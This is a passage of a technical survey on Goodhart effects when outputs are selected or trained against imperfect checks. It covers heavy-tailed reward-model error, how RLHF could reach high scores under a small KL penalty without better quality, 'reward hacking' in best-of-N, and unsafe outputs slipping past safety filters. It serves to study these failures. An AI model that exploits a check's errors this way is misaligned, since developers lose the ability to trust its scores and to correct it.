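2. The error is subexponential. This means that for two independent errors X₁ and X₂, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
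3. Quality has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, so that for some p > 1, t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

The second condition formalizes the single big jump. The sum of two errors is large about twice as often as one error is, because either one can be large. Power-law and log-normal errors satisfy this condition, and so do errors with tails like e^(−√x). It is slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, but the heavy-tailed distributions that fail it are contrived.

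Under the third condition, quality can be heavy-tailed too, as long as its tail is clearly lighter than the error's. If errors exceed t with probability proportional to 1/t³, a quality tail of 1/t⁵ meets the condition, but a tail of 1/t^3.5 is not light enough, even though it is lighter than the error's.

Under these conditions, as the threshold rises,

E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V].

The average quality of the selected outputs approaches the average with no selection at all, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

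The proof divides the possible values of quality into four regions. In one illustration, the threshold is 25 and the boundaries are at −4, 4 and 21. Outputs with quality below −4 are rare and need an even larger error to pass, so they hardly affect the average. Outputs between 4 and 21 need quality and error to be fairly large together, which is rare by the single big jump principle. Outputs above 21 need little or no error to pass, but they are much rarer than large errors because quality has the lighter tail. The remaining outputs, the ordinary ones between −4 and 4, need an error of at least 21 to 29, depending on their quality. As the threshold rises, the error's tail becomes so flat across this region that every output in it has nearly the same chance of passing. The selected outputs therefore have nearly the same mix of quality as before selection. In the full proof, the region of ordinary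 outputs widens slowly as the threshold rises, until it contains almost everything.

"Catastrophic" here means only that average quality returns to its level before selection. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a forum post that sets out the full proof, also shows that selection can't do worse than that when the error is independent of quality. An output with error x passes if its quality is at least t − x, and keeping only outputs above some level of quality can't lower their average quality. Since this is true for every x, it is also true on average over all errors. The result also holds for best-of-N, which is equivalent to applying such a threshold at a randomly chosen level. Heavy tails can therefore erase the gain from extra draws, but they can't make the winner worse on average than a random output unless the error depends on quality.

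A return to the average can still be serious. In the example, 70% of unselected outputs are wrong, and a developer who trusts a score of 50 will use an average output believing it to be exceptional.

### Useless selection and harmful selection

El-Mhamdi and Hoang reach similar conclusions by asking whether score and quality remain correlated among the top scorers. Under exponential error, they found that quality plateaus and the correlation is zero. This is an example of their weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further selection is useless. Power-law error produces the strong, harmful form if quality is spread evenly over a fixed range. As selection tightens, the average quality of the selected items first rises and then falls back to what it would be without selection. The correlation among the top scorers becomes negative before it fades to zero.

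A negative correlation can arise even though the error is independent of quality and good outputs start with an advantage, because worse outputs need larger errors to reach the threshold. When the error is heavy-tailed, the larger the error needed, the further it tends to overshoot. With the fourth-power density and a threshold of 10, a wrong output needs an error of at least 10, and errors above 10 average 15. A correct output needs an error of at least 9, and errors above 9 average 13.5. Wrong outputs that pass therefore score 15 on average, while correct ones score 14.5, including their one-point advantage. Choosing the highest scorers among those that pass favours the wrong ones.

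With an exponential error of mean 1, the average overshoot is 1 at any threshold, so both kinds of output average 11 and the correlation is zero. With a standard normal error, the overshoot shrinks as the required error grows, so correct outputs average slightly higher.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest, based on the power-law case, that selecting a smaller fraction of outputs than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality over all outputs. By this rule, a developer should keep at least the top 49% of outputs when the correlation is 0.9. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995.

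These figures are too strict for a general rule. They come from an approximation for small errors that are always positive and most common at their minimum size. In the example with Student's t error, the correlation between score and quality is only about 0.26, so the formula would rule out any selection. Yet choosing the best of 10 raises accuracy from 30% to 53%. The figures do show that a high overall correlation does not guarantee safety, since it mostly reflects ordinary outputs.

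If quality also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail is heavier. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when quality has the heavier tail, its correlation with the score approaches 1 among the top scorers. An extreme score is then more likely to come from an extremely good output. When the error has the heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative, but this can require very strong selection. In one of their numerical examples, it happens only when someone selects about one output in 4 million.

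They have no proof for log-normal errors, but their calculations suggest that quality rises, falls, and then rises again to a new high. They warn that these numerical results may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, quality must eventually return to its average by Theorem 5, because log-normal errors are subexponential and quality has a fixed maximum in their example.

Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's different definitions, the Goodhart effect from independent heavy-tailed error counts as weak, because quality returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum.

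### Real scores have a maximum

One objection is that a score with a maximum can't strictly be heavy-tailed. Even a reward model with no fixed scale has a highest possible score, because it can take only finitely many texts as input. The theorems describe what happens as scores go to infinity, which real scores can't do.

The objection is correct about the limit, but a maximum score doesn't necessarily prevent the damage. Its effect depends on how high it is and what happens to outputs that reach it. Suppose that in the fourth-power example the developer caps scores at 5, so that every output that would have scored more gets exactly 5. Of the outputs at the cap, 46% are correct. Once some drafts have reached it, the developer can only choose among them at random, so accuracy stays at 46% instead of falling with further draws. But if the cap is 50, only 31% of the outputs that reach it are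 correct, so almost all the gain is lost before the cap takes effect.

In theory, limiting the size of the error reverses this conclusion. Suppose the check in the Student's t example never errs by more than 50 points. Only a correct output can then score above 50, so with enough draws the winner is certain to be correct. But only about one output in 6 million scores above 50. A developer who draws 10,000 outputs still gets a correct winner only about a third of the time, much less often than when picking the best of 10.

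The winner of N draws comes from roughly the top 1/N of scores, so a maximum that only one output in 6 million can reach has no noticeable effect on someone drawing 1,000. For a developer with a limited budget, the question is therefore whether the error is effectively heavy-tailed over the scores within reach. Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, and the results mostly pointed to light tails.

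The objection has more force against checks with an open-ended scale. If an AI judge grades out of 10 and is usually right to within a point, there is little room for an error many times larger than usual. On an open-ended scale, a check with the same typical error could be off by hundreds of times that amount. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades stocks and is rewarded by profit. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and if a developer caps the reward, the system has no incentive to take huge gains and losses into account. The cap therefore makes the reward a less accurate measure of what the developer wants.

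This account doesn't apply to pass-or-fail checks, because their errors have practically no tail. Any harm must come from how often these checks accept wrong outputs.

### Why a penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't help

So far the generator has stayed fixed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer instead trains the generator to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. Developers know that the reward model is imperfect, so they usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

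D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where Q(x) is the probability that the original model produces output x and P(x) is the probability that the trained one does. The divergence is zero if the two models are identical. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original will keep producing the kinds of outputs that the reward model judges well.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope can fail when the score is heavy-tailed. For any average score, however high, and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, there is a trained model that reaches that score and stays within that limit.

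The construction moves a small amount of probability onto outputs with extreme scores. Suppose outputs score above t with probability 1/t³ under the original model, and the goal is to raise the average score by at least 10. The trained model can do this by producing outputs that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases. Such outputs had a probability of one in a billion under the original model, so they become 10 million times as common. The KL divergence is still only about 0.15, because it uses the logarithm of that ratio and weights it by the 1% frequency. Producing outputs that score above a million in one case out of 100,000 also raises the average by at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003. Going further into the tail can make the divergence as small as one likes.

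This doesn't work with an exponential tail, where outputs score above t with probability e^(−t). The same two changes each give a divergence of about 10, because extreme outputs are so rare that the logarithm grows as fast as t.

A second theorem implies that if quality is light-tailed, a model with a very small KL divergence from the original must have nearly the same average quality. So if the error also makes the score heavy-tailed, some models have enormous average scores, almost no penalty and almost no improvement in quality. Such a model might be hard to recognise from its outputs. In the second version above, 99,999 outputs in 100,000 are ordinary.

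The penalty works as intended when error is light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality is also light-tailed but has no maximum, the average quality of the best model under the penalty grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

The negative result shows that bad models with high scores and small penalties exist, but it doesn't show that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that these models are one family among many that do well on the training objective, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that both the score and the divergence will keep growing, which could allow quality to grow too. They worry more about developers holding the divergence at a fixed level. With the divergence fixed, average quality can rise only so far if V is light-tailed. A model that already scores highly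 can then gain more by making its rare extreme outputs more extreme than by improving its ordinary ones.

For RLHF, the result therefore mainly removes a guarantee rather than predicting failure. A developer can't cite a small KL divergence as evidence that the reward model's errors have done no damage.

### Is best-of-N less exposed than training?

The construction above doesn't work with best-of-N, which can make an output at most N times as common as it was. Raising an output's probability from one in a billion to 1% would take at least 10 million draws. Choosing the better of two drafts has a KL divergence of about 0.19, slightly more than the 0.15 in the first version of the construction. But it can at most double an output's probability, while the trained model multiplied it by 10 million.

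Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, turn this difference into a bound. They assume that rewards have sub-Weibull tails, which means that for some positive constants K and θ,

P(|U| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−(t/K)^θ).

The tail falls off about as fast as a normal one when θ is 2 and exponentially when θ is 1. Values below 1 allow heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues show that the average score of the best-of-N winner grows no faster than about (log N)^(1/θ). With θ = 0.5, this bound only quadruples when N rises from 1,000 to a million. Under a KL penalty, by contrast, the average score can be arbitrarily high at any fixed divergence. They conclude that severe catastrophic Goodhart does not occur with best-of-N under such rewards.

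This conclusion applies only to sub-Weibull tails. These include e^(−√t) but exclude power laws, which fall more slowly than the bound allows for any positive θ. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the fourth-power error in the running example. With that error, the winner's score grows roughly as the cube root of N, so it increases about tenfold when the budget rises from 1,000 to a million.

Zhang and colleagues bound the winner's score, not its quality. Their bound also limits how far the score can exceed the quality, so a developer using best-of-N will be misled less than one who trains against the same check could be. But it doesn't ensure that the winner is good. An error with a tail like e^(−√t) satisfies their assumption and is also subexponential. If that error is independent of quality and quality has a fixed maximum, Theorem 5 applies. The winner's score grows slowly, as their bound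 requires, but its quality still returns to that of a random output.

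## The view that harm depends on which outputs the errors favour

The guarantee that selection does no worse on average than a random draw depends on good and bad outputs being equally likely to receive any given error. Real checks often treat the two differently. An AI judge might overrate confident nonsense, or grade competent answers consistently and strange ones erratically. If the largest overestimates go mostly to bad outputs, the selected output can be worse on average than a random one, even when every error is normally distributed. Heavy-tailed errors can also be harmless if the heavy tail is in the errors of good outputs.

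### When better outputs lose points

Suppose that quality V and error X are jointly normal with mean zero but may be correlated. The method that gave the shrinkage factor in the independent case still works, with an extra covariance term above and below the line:

E[V | U = u] = u · (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2 Cov(V, X)).

Let Var(V) be 1, Var(X) be 4 and the covariance be −1.5. The slope is then (1 − 1.5) / (1 + 4 − 3) = −0.25, so expected quality falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. An AI judge could behave this way if it rewards confident language and the more careful summaries are worded less confidently. With these figures, the error is 1.5 points lower on average for each extra point of quality, so a summary that is one point better scores half a point lower on average.

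Scores have a variance of 2 here, as in the earlier example with independent errors of variance 1. The winning scores are therefore the same, but the outputs that achieve them are very different.

| Attempt budget | Winner's score | True quality, independent error | True quality, correlated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | −0.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −0.89 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −1.15 |

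An average output has quality zero, so with correlated error even the best-scoring of 10 draws is worse than a random one. A developer can't detect this from the scores, which have exactly the same distribution in both cases.

It is easy to detect by grading a few outputs, though. Given two random outputs, this judge prefers the better one only 38% of the time, so it would score below chance on any ordinary accuracy test. In the jointly normal case, the slope is the same at every score, so a check that misleads at the top also misleads in the middle.

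The slope is negative only if the covariance between quality and error is below −Var(V). A covariance can't be larger in size than the product of the two standard deviations, so this requires error to vary more than quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume the opposite, so they find that quality rises without limit however the two are correlated.

Negative covariance can even make a check understate differences in quality. If Var(V) is 4, Var(X) is 1 and the covariance is again −1.5, the slope is 1.25. This could describe a judge that gives good essays too little credit and bad ones too much, but still ranks them fairly well. The winner is then better on average than its score suggests.

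### When bad outputs are harder to judge

A failure that is harder to notice occurs when the check's errors average zero for every kind of output but vary more for bad ones. Suppose again that 30% of outputs are correct, with quality 1, and the rest are wrong, with quality 0. All errors are normally distributed with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 1 for correct outputs and 1.5 for wrong ones. The table compares this check with one whose errors have a standard deviation of 1 for both.

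| Score | Chance of being correct, equal errors | Chance of being correct, unequal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 45% |
| 2 | 66% | 49% |
| 3 | 84% | 39% |
| 4 | 93% | 20% |
| 5 | 97% | 5% |

To score 5, a correct output needs an error of 4, or four standard deviations. A wrong output needs an error of 5, but this is only 3.3 standard deviations for wrong outputs. The correct output's one-point advantage matters at ordinary scores, but at high scores the wider spread of the wrong outputs' errors outweighs it.

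Gui and colleagues prove a general version. They let quality take any values within a fixed range and assume that the error at quality v is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v). If σ is continuous and largest at a single quality level that the generator can produce, the expected quality of an output with an extremely high score approaches that level. To see why, take the logarithm of the density of a score s at quality v, leaving out terms that don't grow with s:

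−s² / (2σ(v)²) + s · v / σ(v)².

The first term grows with the square of the score and depends on quality only through σ. Quality appears directly only in the second term, which grows more slowly. A sufficiently high score is therefore evidence mainly of how erratic the check was, and only secondarily of how good the output is. The theorem implies that best-of-N eventually selects the outputs on which the check is most erratic, whether those are the worst or the best.

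Gui and colleagues simulated both cases with up to 512 draws. Quality was spread evenly between about −1.73 and 1.73, and the error's standard deviation was about 7.4 times as large at one end of that range as at the other. They scaled the error to give six correlations between score and quality. When errors were largest on good outputs, the winner's quality was highest at 512 draws in all six settings.

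When errors were largest on bad outputs, quality peaked and then fell in the four settings with correlations from 0.5 to 0.8. The peaks came at 4, 6, 12 and 32 draws respectively. In the worst setting, quality fell by 1.94 from its peak, which is more than the gap between the best possible output and an average one, so the selected output must have ended up below average. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, quality did not fall within 512 draws, although the theorem implies that it eventually would. Quality fell at a correlation of 0.8 even though the check still ranked random pairs correctly 83% of the time.

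Unequal errors aren't always harmful. Suppose the spread of the check's error is proportional to the distance of an output's quality from zero, so that the check is least reliable for very good and very bad outputs. If the best and worst outputs are equally far from zero, their errors have the same spread, and strong selection favours the best output because its quality is higher. But if the worst output is further from zero than the best, its errors have a wider spread, and selection converges on the worst output as it gets stronger.

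These results give an order of priority, which Gui and colleagues state for right-or-wrong outputs. An extreme score most likely comes from the group whose scores have the heavier tail. If the tails have the same shape, it most likely comes from the group with the larger spread. The difference in quality matters only if the spreads are also equal. The developer who benefits from selection under independent normal error is in this last situation.

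The weight of the tail alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome. Suppose 30% of outputs are correct, and correct outputs score above s with probability 1/s² and wrong ones with probability 1/s³. Both tails are heavy, but 81% of outputs that score above 10 are correct, as are 98% of those above 100.

### A contest between two top scores

In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyse best-of-N by comparing the highest-scoring correct output with the highest-scoring incorrect one. Best-of-N returns a correct output exactly when the correct one scores higher. If a share p of outputs is correct, n draws contain about np correct outputs and n(1 − p) incorrect ones.

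This lets us predict both ends of the accuracy curve. Going from one draw to two improves accuracy if a random correct output outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With normally distributed scores, this happens when the correct outputs have the higher mean. With a very large number of draws, the top-scoring output almost always comes from the group with the larger spread, whatever the means. Yano and colleagues combine the two ends into four patterns, shown here for normal scores with unequal means and spreads.

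| Higher mean | Larger spread | Accuracy as draws increase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Correct | Incorrect | Rises at first, then falls towards zero |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | Falls towards zero |

At small budgets, a check in the third row looks helpful but later fails, while a check in the second row looks useless but would succeed with enough draws. Yano and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for the third row.

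Even when accuracy rises towards 100%, it rises more slowly than with a perfect check. Selection with a perfect check fails only if all n draws are incorrect, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ if a fraction p of outputs is correct. When p is 30%, that is about 3% with 10 draws and practically zero with 100. For an imperfect check with normally distributed scores, Yano and colleagues show that the failure rate falls roughly as a power of n when the scores of correct outputs have the larger spread. If their spread is 1.5 times that of incorrect outputs, the power is 1.25, so ten times as many draws cut the failure rate to about one-eighteenth, ignoring factors that change more slowly.

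For the third row, Yano and colleagues also estimate when the incorrect outputs catch up. The highest of n standard normal draws is roughly √(2 ln n). Let the correct and incorrect scores have means μc and μw and standard deviations σc and σw. The two top scores are then level when

μc + σc √(2 ln n) = μw + σw √(2 ln n),

which gives

n* = exp( (μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²) ).

With a mean gap of 1 and σc = 1, n* is about 270,000 if σw is 1.2, about 3,000 if it is 1.25, about 260 if it is 1.3, and about 7 if it is 1.5. Because n* is very sensitive to the difference between the spreads, a developer would have to measure both very precisely to get a useful estimate.

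The formula is also a rough approximation, and a poor one when n is small. The highest of seven standard normal draws averages 1.35, but the formula uses 2. It also does not account for p, although seven draws would contain only about two correct outputs if p is 0.3. Yano and colleagues build an early-stopping rule on n*, but never let it stop before 32 draws because they consider the approximation unreliable below that number.

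The value n* is the scale at which the incorrect outputs catch up, and it can differ greatly from the budget that maximises accuracy. The table shows how often the winner is correct when 30% of outputs are correct and the mean gap and σc are both 1.

| Attempt budget | Accuracy with σw = 1.25 | Accuracy with σw = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 53% | 43% |
| 100 | 54% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 10% |

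With σw = 1.5, accuracy peaks at about 44% with around six draws, close to n*. With σw = 1.25, it peaks at about 55% with around 40 draws, and has dropped to 43% by 3,000 draws, the crossover point given by n*. Yano and colleagues report that n* agreed well with the best budget in their simulations, but this example suggests that it won't always. Accuracy begins to fall as soon as new top scorers are wrong more often than the ones they replace, which can happen long before the top incorrect score catches up with the top correct one.

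Ordinary accuracy tests barely detect the problem. The check ranks a random correct output above a random incorrect one 76% of the time when both spreads are 1, 73% when σw = 1.25, and 71% when σw = 1.5. A developer would probably consider these three checks about equally good. Yet with 1,000 draws, the top-scoring output is correct 10% of the time under one of them, while under another, accuracy keeps improving as the number of draws grows.

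### A lighter tail that seems to do more damage

When heavy-tailed error is independent of quality, a heavier tail makes selection fail sooner. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed an example in which the reverse seems to happen. Quality V is exponential with mean 1, so its minimum is zero. For an output of quality v, the error exceeds x (for x of at least 1) with probability

P(X > x | V = v) = exp( −v(xᵏ − 1) ).

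Better outputs are much less likely to receive large errors. Averaged over all outputs, the error X has a power-law tail, P(X > x) = 1/xᵏ, which is lighter when k is larger.

The average quality of outputs with large errors is the mean of v given X > x. The exponential density e^(−v) times the probability above is proportional to e^(−v·xᵏ), so v given X > x has an exponential distribution with mean 1/xᵏ. Nearly all of an extreme score is error, so the same formula describes outputs that score above a high threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the average quality of these outputs falls towards zero as 1/uᵏ when the threshold u rises, which meets their definition of the strong form of Goodhart's law.

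Average quality falls faster when the tail is lighter. Among outputs that score above 40, it is about 0.0006 if k is 2 and about 0.0000004 if k is 4, compared with 1 for a random output.

But this comparison holds the score fixed, whereas a developer doing best-of-N fixes the number of draws. A score above 40 is also much rarer with the lighter tail. It occurs once in about 2.6 million draws when k is 4 and once in 1,600 when k is 2. In both cases the average quality of the selected outputs is about equal to the fraction selected. So when selection is strong enough, choosing the same fraction of outputs does the same damage whatever the tail. The example is better evidence that dependence can push quality to its minimum than that lighter tails are more dangerous.

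### A rare class that takes over

Outputs that cause this kind of harm can be rare. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study a procedure with two checks. A safety filter discards outputs it classifies as unsafe, and a reward model then picks the highest-scoring output among the rest. If the filter lets some unsafe outputs through, the second step may favour them.

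The toy problem has three classes of output. Safe outputs that pass the filter make up 39% of draws and have a true reward of 0.8. Unsafe outputs that pass by mistake make up 1% and have a true reward of 0.2. The filter correctly rejects the remaining 60%. The reward model's errors are normally distributed with mean zero, but their standard deviation is 0.2 for the safe outputs that pass and 1 for the unsafe ones.

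The unsafe share of returned outputs rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws. The average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200, the value for an unsafe output. When Wachi and colleagues instead picked at random among the outputs that passed the filter, the unsafe share stayed near its starting level, so the filter's mistakes alone don't explain the rise.

Unsafe outputs take over because their errors are larger. A thousand draws contain about 390 safe outputs, and the highest score among them is about 1.4. Only about 10 unsafe outputs pass the filter, but the highest score among those is about 1.7. The safe outputs' greater number doesn't make up for their errors having a fifth of the spread, because the maximum of a set of normal draws grows slowly with the number of draws.

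Wachi and colleagues prove that if true rewards stay within a fixed range and the reward model's errors have a wider normal tail on the unsafe outputs that pass than on safe ones, the chance of selecting an unsafe output approaches 100% as the sampling budget grows. The fivefold difference in their toy problem makes this happen unusually quickly, so the budget at which it happens there is a poor guide to real checks.

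They also give an example that needs no tail. There are only two possible outputs, one safe and one unsafe, and both pass the filter. The generator produces the unsafe one with probability ε, and the reward model scores it slightly higher than the safe one. Best-of-N returns the unsafe output if it appears at least once, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. If ε is 1%, that is 63% with 100 draws and 99% with 500. The reward model's average error can be arbitrarily close to zero, because its only mistake is small and affects an output that rarely appears. Selection still favours the unsafe output because even a slightly higher score is enough.

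### Which failures are regressional and which are extremal

The terms "regressional" and "extremal" describe how a failure arises, regardless of how bad it is. A dramatic failure is therefore not necessarily extremal, and a regressional one is not necessarily a predictable discount. In regressional Goodhart, selection favours the proxy's error along with quality. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases where the relationship between proxy and quality has changed.

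Heavy-tailed error that is independent of quality is therefore regressional in form, even though the whole gain disappears. The rule U = V + X holds at every score with the same distribution of X, and selection picks out larger and larger values of X.

An extremal failure can occur when an AI judge scores research reports by counting their sources. Suppose each source up to 15 adds one point of quality because it supports a claim, and each one beyond 15 subtracts a point because it is padding. The developer has tested the judge only on reports with up to 10 sources, where the score equals the quality exactly. A large search then finds a report with 25 sources, which scores 25 but has a quality of 5. The tested range contained no error for selection to exploit, and the developer could not have predicted the failure from the tested reports. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime.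 One of their examples is the relationship between height and wind speed, which changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

The correlated normal check with a slope of −0.25 arguably belongs in neither category, because higher scores predict lower quality from the start and that relationship never collapses.

The line between regressional and extremal Goodhart blurs when a developer has misjudged the error. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a proxy with an extra cause that nobody has accounted for. They count the result as a worse regressional effect if that cause has the same distribution as the assumed error, and as "model insufficiency", one of their two kinds of extremal Goodhart, if the distribution is different. By that test, the same check with heavy-tailed error is regressional for a developer who knows about the tail and extremal for one who assumed the error was normally distributed.

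Unequal errors raise the same difficulty. With σw = 1.5, the chance that an output is correct rises with its score up to about 1.8 and then falls. A developer who had fitted a rising line to ordinary scores would say that the relationship had changed. But each group's errors follow the same distribution throughout, so a developer who had measured the spread of errors in both groups would have expected the fall.

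A workable rule is to call a failure regressional if the error distribution the developer could estimate from tested outputs still holds among the selected outputs, and extremal if it doesn't. By this rule, unequal normal errors are regressional. The rare unsafe class in the toy problem is also regressional if the developer has tested enough outputs to see it and measure its spread. A sample of 300 outputs has a 95% chance of including at least one from that class, but measuring the spread would take many more.

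This makes the category depend partly on how much the developer has tested. With a fixed generator and a fixed check, best-of-N can return only outputs that the generator already produces, and the joint distribution of score and quality doesn't change. A large enough test sample would therefore have included some reports like the one with 25 sources. Training the generator, however, can make some outputs common even if no feasible sample from the original model would have contained them.

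## The view that false passes put a ceiling on retrying

The errors of a pass-or-fail check have essentially no tail, so the damage depends on how often wrong outputs pass compared with how often the generator gets the task right. Making more attempts at a given task raises the chance that some output passes, but it doesn't make a passing output more likely to be correct.

### The chance that a pass is correct

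Suppose a generator solves a particular task with probability p on each attempt. The check accepts every correct output, but it also accepts a fraction ε of the wrong ones. An attempt passes correctly with probability p and falsely with probability (1 − p)ε, so

P(correct | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)ε).

The attempt number doesn't appear in this formula. The loop makes a tenth attempt only if the first nine failed the check, which has probability r⁹, where r is the chance that one attempt fails. The tenth attempt therefore gives a correct pass with probability r⁹ · p and a false pass with probability r⁹ · (1 − p)ε. The factor r⁹ cancels when we calculate the fraction of passes that are correct. If ε is 2% and the generator solves the task half the time, 98% of passes are correct on any attempt. If the generator solves the task 1% of the time, only 34% are correct.

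Adding up the attempts gives the probability that the loop returns a correct output within N tries:

p / (p + (1 − p)ε) · (1 − rᴺ).

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives a more general version of this formula and calls the first factor the precision ceiling. The second factor is the chance that anything passes, which approaches 1 as N grows. For the task with p = 1%, retrying is well worth it because it raises the chance of a correct result from 1% to almost 34%, but more retries cannot raise it beyond that.

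The harder the task, the better the check has to be. For 95% of passes to be correct, the check can accept at most about one in 19 wrong outputs if the generator solves the task half the time. The limit falls to about one in 1,900 if the generator succeeds once in 100 attempts, and to about one in 190,000 if it succeeds once in 10,000.

Iyengar's formula also allows for a check that rejects some correct outputs. If the check accepts only a fraction τ of them, τp replaces p in the formula for a correct pass. If ε is zero, wrongful rejections only add attempts. Otherwise they also lower the ceiling, because each extra attempt is another chance for the generator to produce a false pass. In the example with p = 1%, rejecting half of all correct outputs lowers the ceiling from 34% to 20%.

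False passes may also do harm, for instance when a developer ships a buggy program. Suppose the harm is c times the value of a correct pass. Each attempt then has an average value of p − c(1 − p)ε, which is the same for every attempt the loop reaches. If computation is free, a developer facing a single known task should either keep trying until something passes or never start. Stopping after some number of failed attempts can be best only if the developer doesn't know how hard the task is.

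### Why late passes are worse across many tasks

Suppose half of a developer's tasks have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, with ε = 0.02 for both. On the first attempt, nearly all passes come from the easy tasks, and about 5.5% of passes are false. By the tenth attempt, the loop is just as reliable on each kind of task, but it has finished almost all the easy ones. Most of the remaining tasks are hard, and about 64% of new passes are false.

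The table shows what has happened to all the tasks by the time the loop reaches a given budget.

| Attempt budget | Correct output returned | Wrong output returned | Nothing has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 1% | 73% |
| 5 | 50% | 6% | 44% |
| 10 | 53% | 10% | 37% |
| 100 | 65% | 33% | 2% |
| Unlimited | 66% | 34% | 0% |

With more attempts, the share of tasks truly solved rises and then levels off at 66%, while the share of returned outputs that are correct drops from 94% to 66%. Whether more attempts help or hurt overall depends on how much worse a wrong program is than no program. If it is no worse, more attempts never hurt. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after six attempts, because from the seventh on, more than half of new passes are false. If it does four times as much harm, the developer should stop after three.

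False passes make little difference when the budget is small. With five attempts, retrying with a perfect check would have solved 51% of the tasks, one percentage point more than with the imperfect one. With 100 attempts, it would have solved 82%, compared with 65%. Iyengar proves that the gap is never larger than the number of attempts times the average false-pass rate, so a developer making a few attempts with a good check can nearly ignore it.

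Real tasks do vary this much. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answered correctly 27% of the time on average on one set of 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH benchmark. If the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer for 96% of them. Iyengar calculates that the true figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Switching to another model may not help much with those, because the per-problem success rates of this model and Google's Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80.

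Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, prove that, for any mix of difficulties, the remaining tasks get harder with each round, provided the check is more likely to accept a correct output than a wrong one. Easy tasks are less likely to remain after a round, so the average chance of success among those left falls. If ε is the same for every task, a growing share of passes must therefore be false.

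But if some tasks have much worse tests than others, late passes can be more reliable than early ones. Suppose the generator solves every task 10% of the time, but half the tasks have tests that accept 50% of wrong programs and the other half have tests that accept 0.1%. On the first attempt, 69% of passes are false, nearly all from the badly tested tasks. Those tasks soon pass and are no longer retried, so by the tenth attempt only about 2% of passes are false. A late pass is therefore a warning sign only if difficulty varies more than test quality does, or if the hard tasks also have the weak tests.

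### The experiments on HumanEval and MBPP

Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling for models released up to 2024, including GPT-4o, the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, and Cohere's Command models. They used HumanEval and MBPP, a second set of simple programming problems. They had at least 200 programs from each model for each HumanEval problem, and at least 50 for each MBPP problem. They used the original tests as the check, then graded the programs that passed with the hidden suites, which come from the extended benchmarks HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

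They left out 14 HumanEval and 57 MBPP problems because either some programs passed the extended suite but failed the original tests, or the extended suite seemed faulty. This left 150 HumanEval and 321 MBPP problems, on which the check wrongly rejected almost no programs.

Weaker models had a larger share of false passes, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families. For several models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o. These models can't match GPT-4o by retrying, even with an unlimited budget. The estimates are less certain for the weakest models, because on some problems none of their programs passed. Command Light had no passing programs for a substantial fraction of HumanEval problems, even after 1,000 attempts at each.

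Much of the effect came from coding problems that had poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models were at an even larger disadvantage on these problems alone.

They speculate that weaker models have less "true understanding" of the tasks and so write fragile programs. That may be right, but the formula predicts a lower ceiling for weaker models even if their wrong programs are no more likely to pass the tests. With ε fixed at 10%, a model that solves a task 90% of the time has a ceiling of 99%, and one that solves it 30% of the time has a ceiling of 81%, because the weaker model writes more wrong programs for every correct one.

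In Iyengar's newer results on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the share of wrong programs that pass rises with the model's ability. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but their main result concerns a different rate, the share of passing programs that are wrong. The two findings are compatible because a capable model's mistakes may be harder for tests to catch, but it makes so few that its passes are still more reliable. If the stronger model in the example has an ε of 30% and the weaker one keeps its 10%, the stronger model's ceiling is 97% and the weaker one's is 81%.

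### How many attempts are worth making

In a second experiment on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues penalized false passes. A correct program earned 1 point, a false pass lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, and a problem with no passing program scored 0. They put each model's 200 programs per problem in random order, recorded the average reward for every budget up to 200 programs, and repeated this 1,000 times. Computation carried no penalty, so the risk of a false pass was the only reason to stop early.

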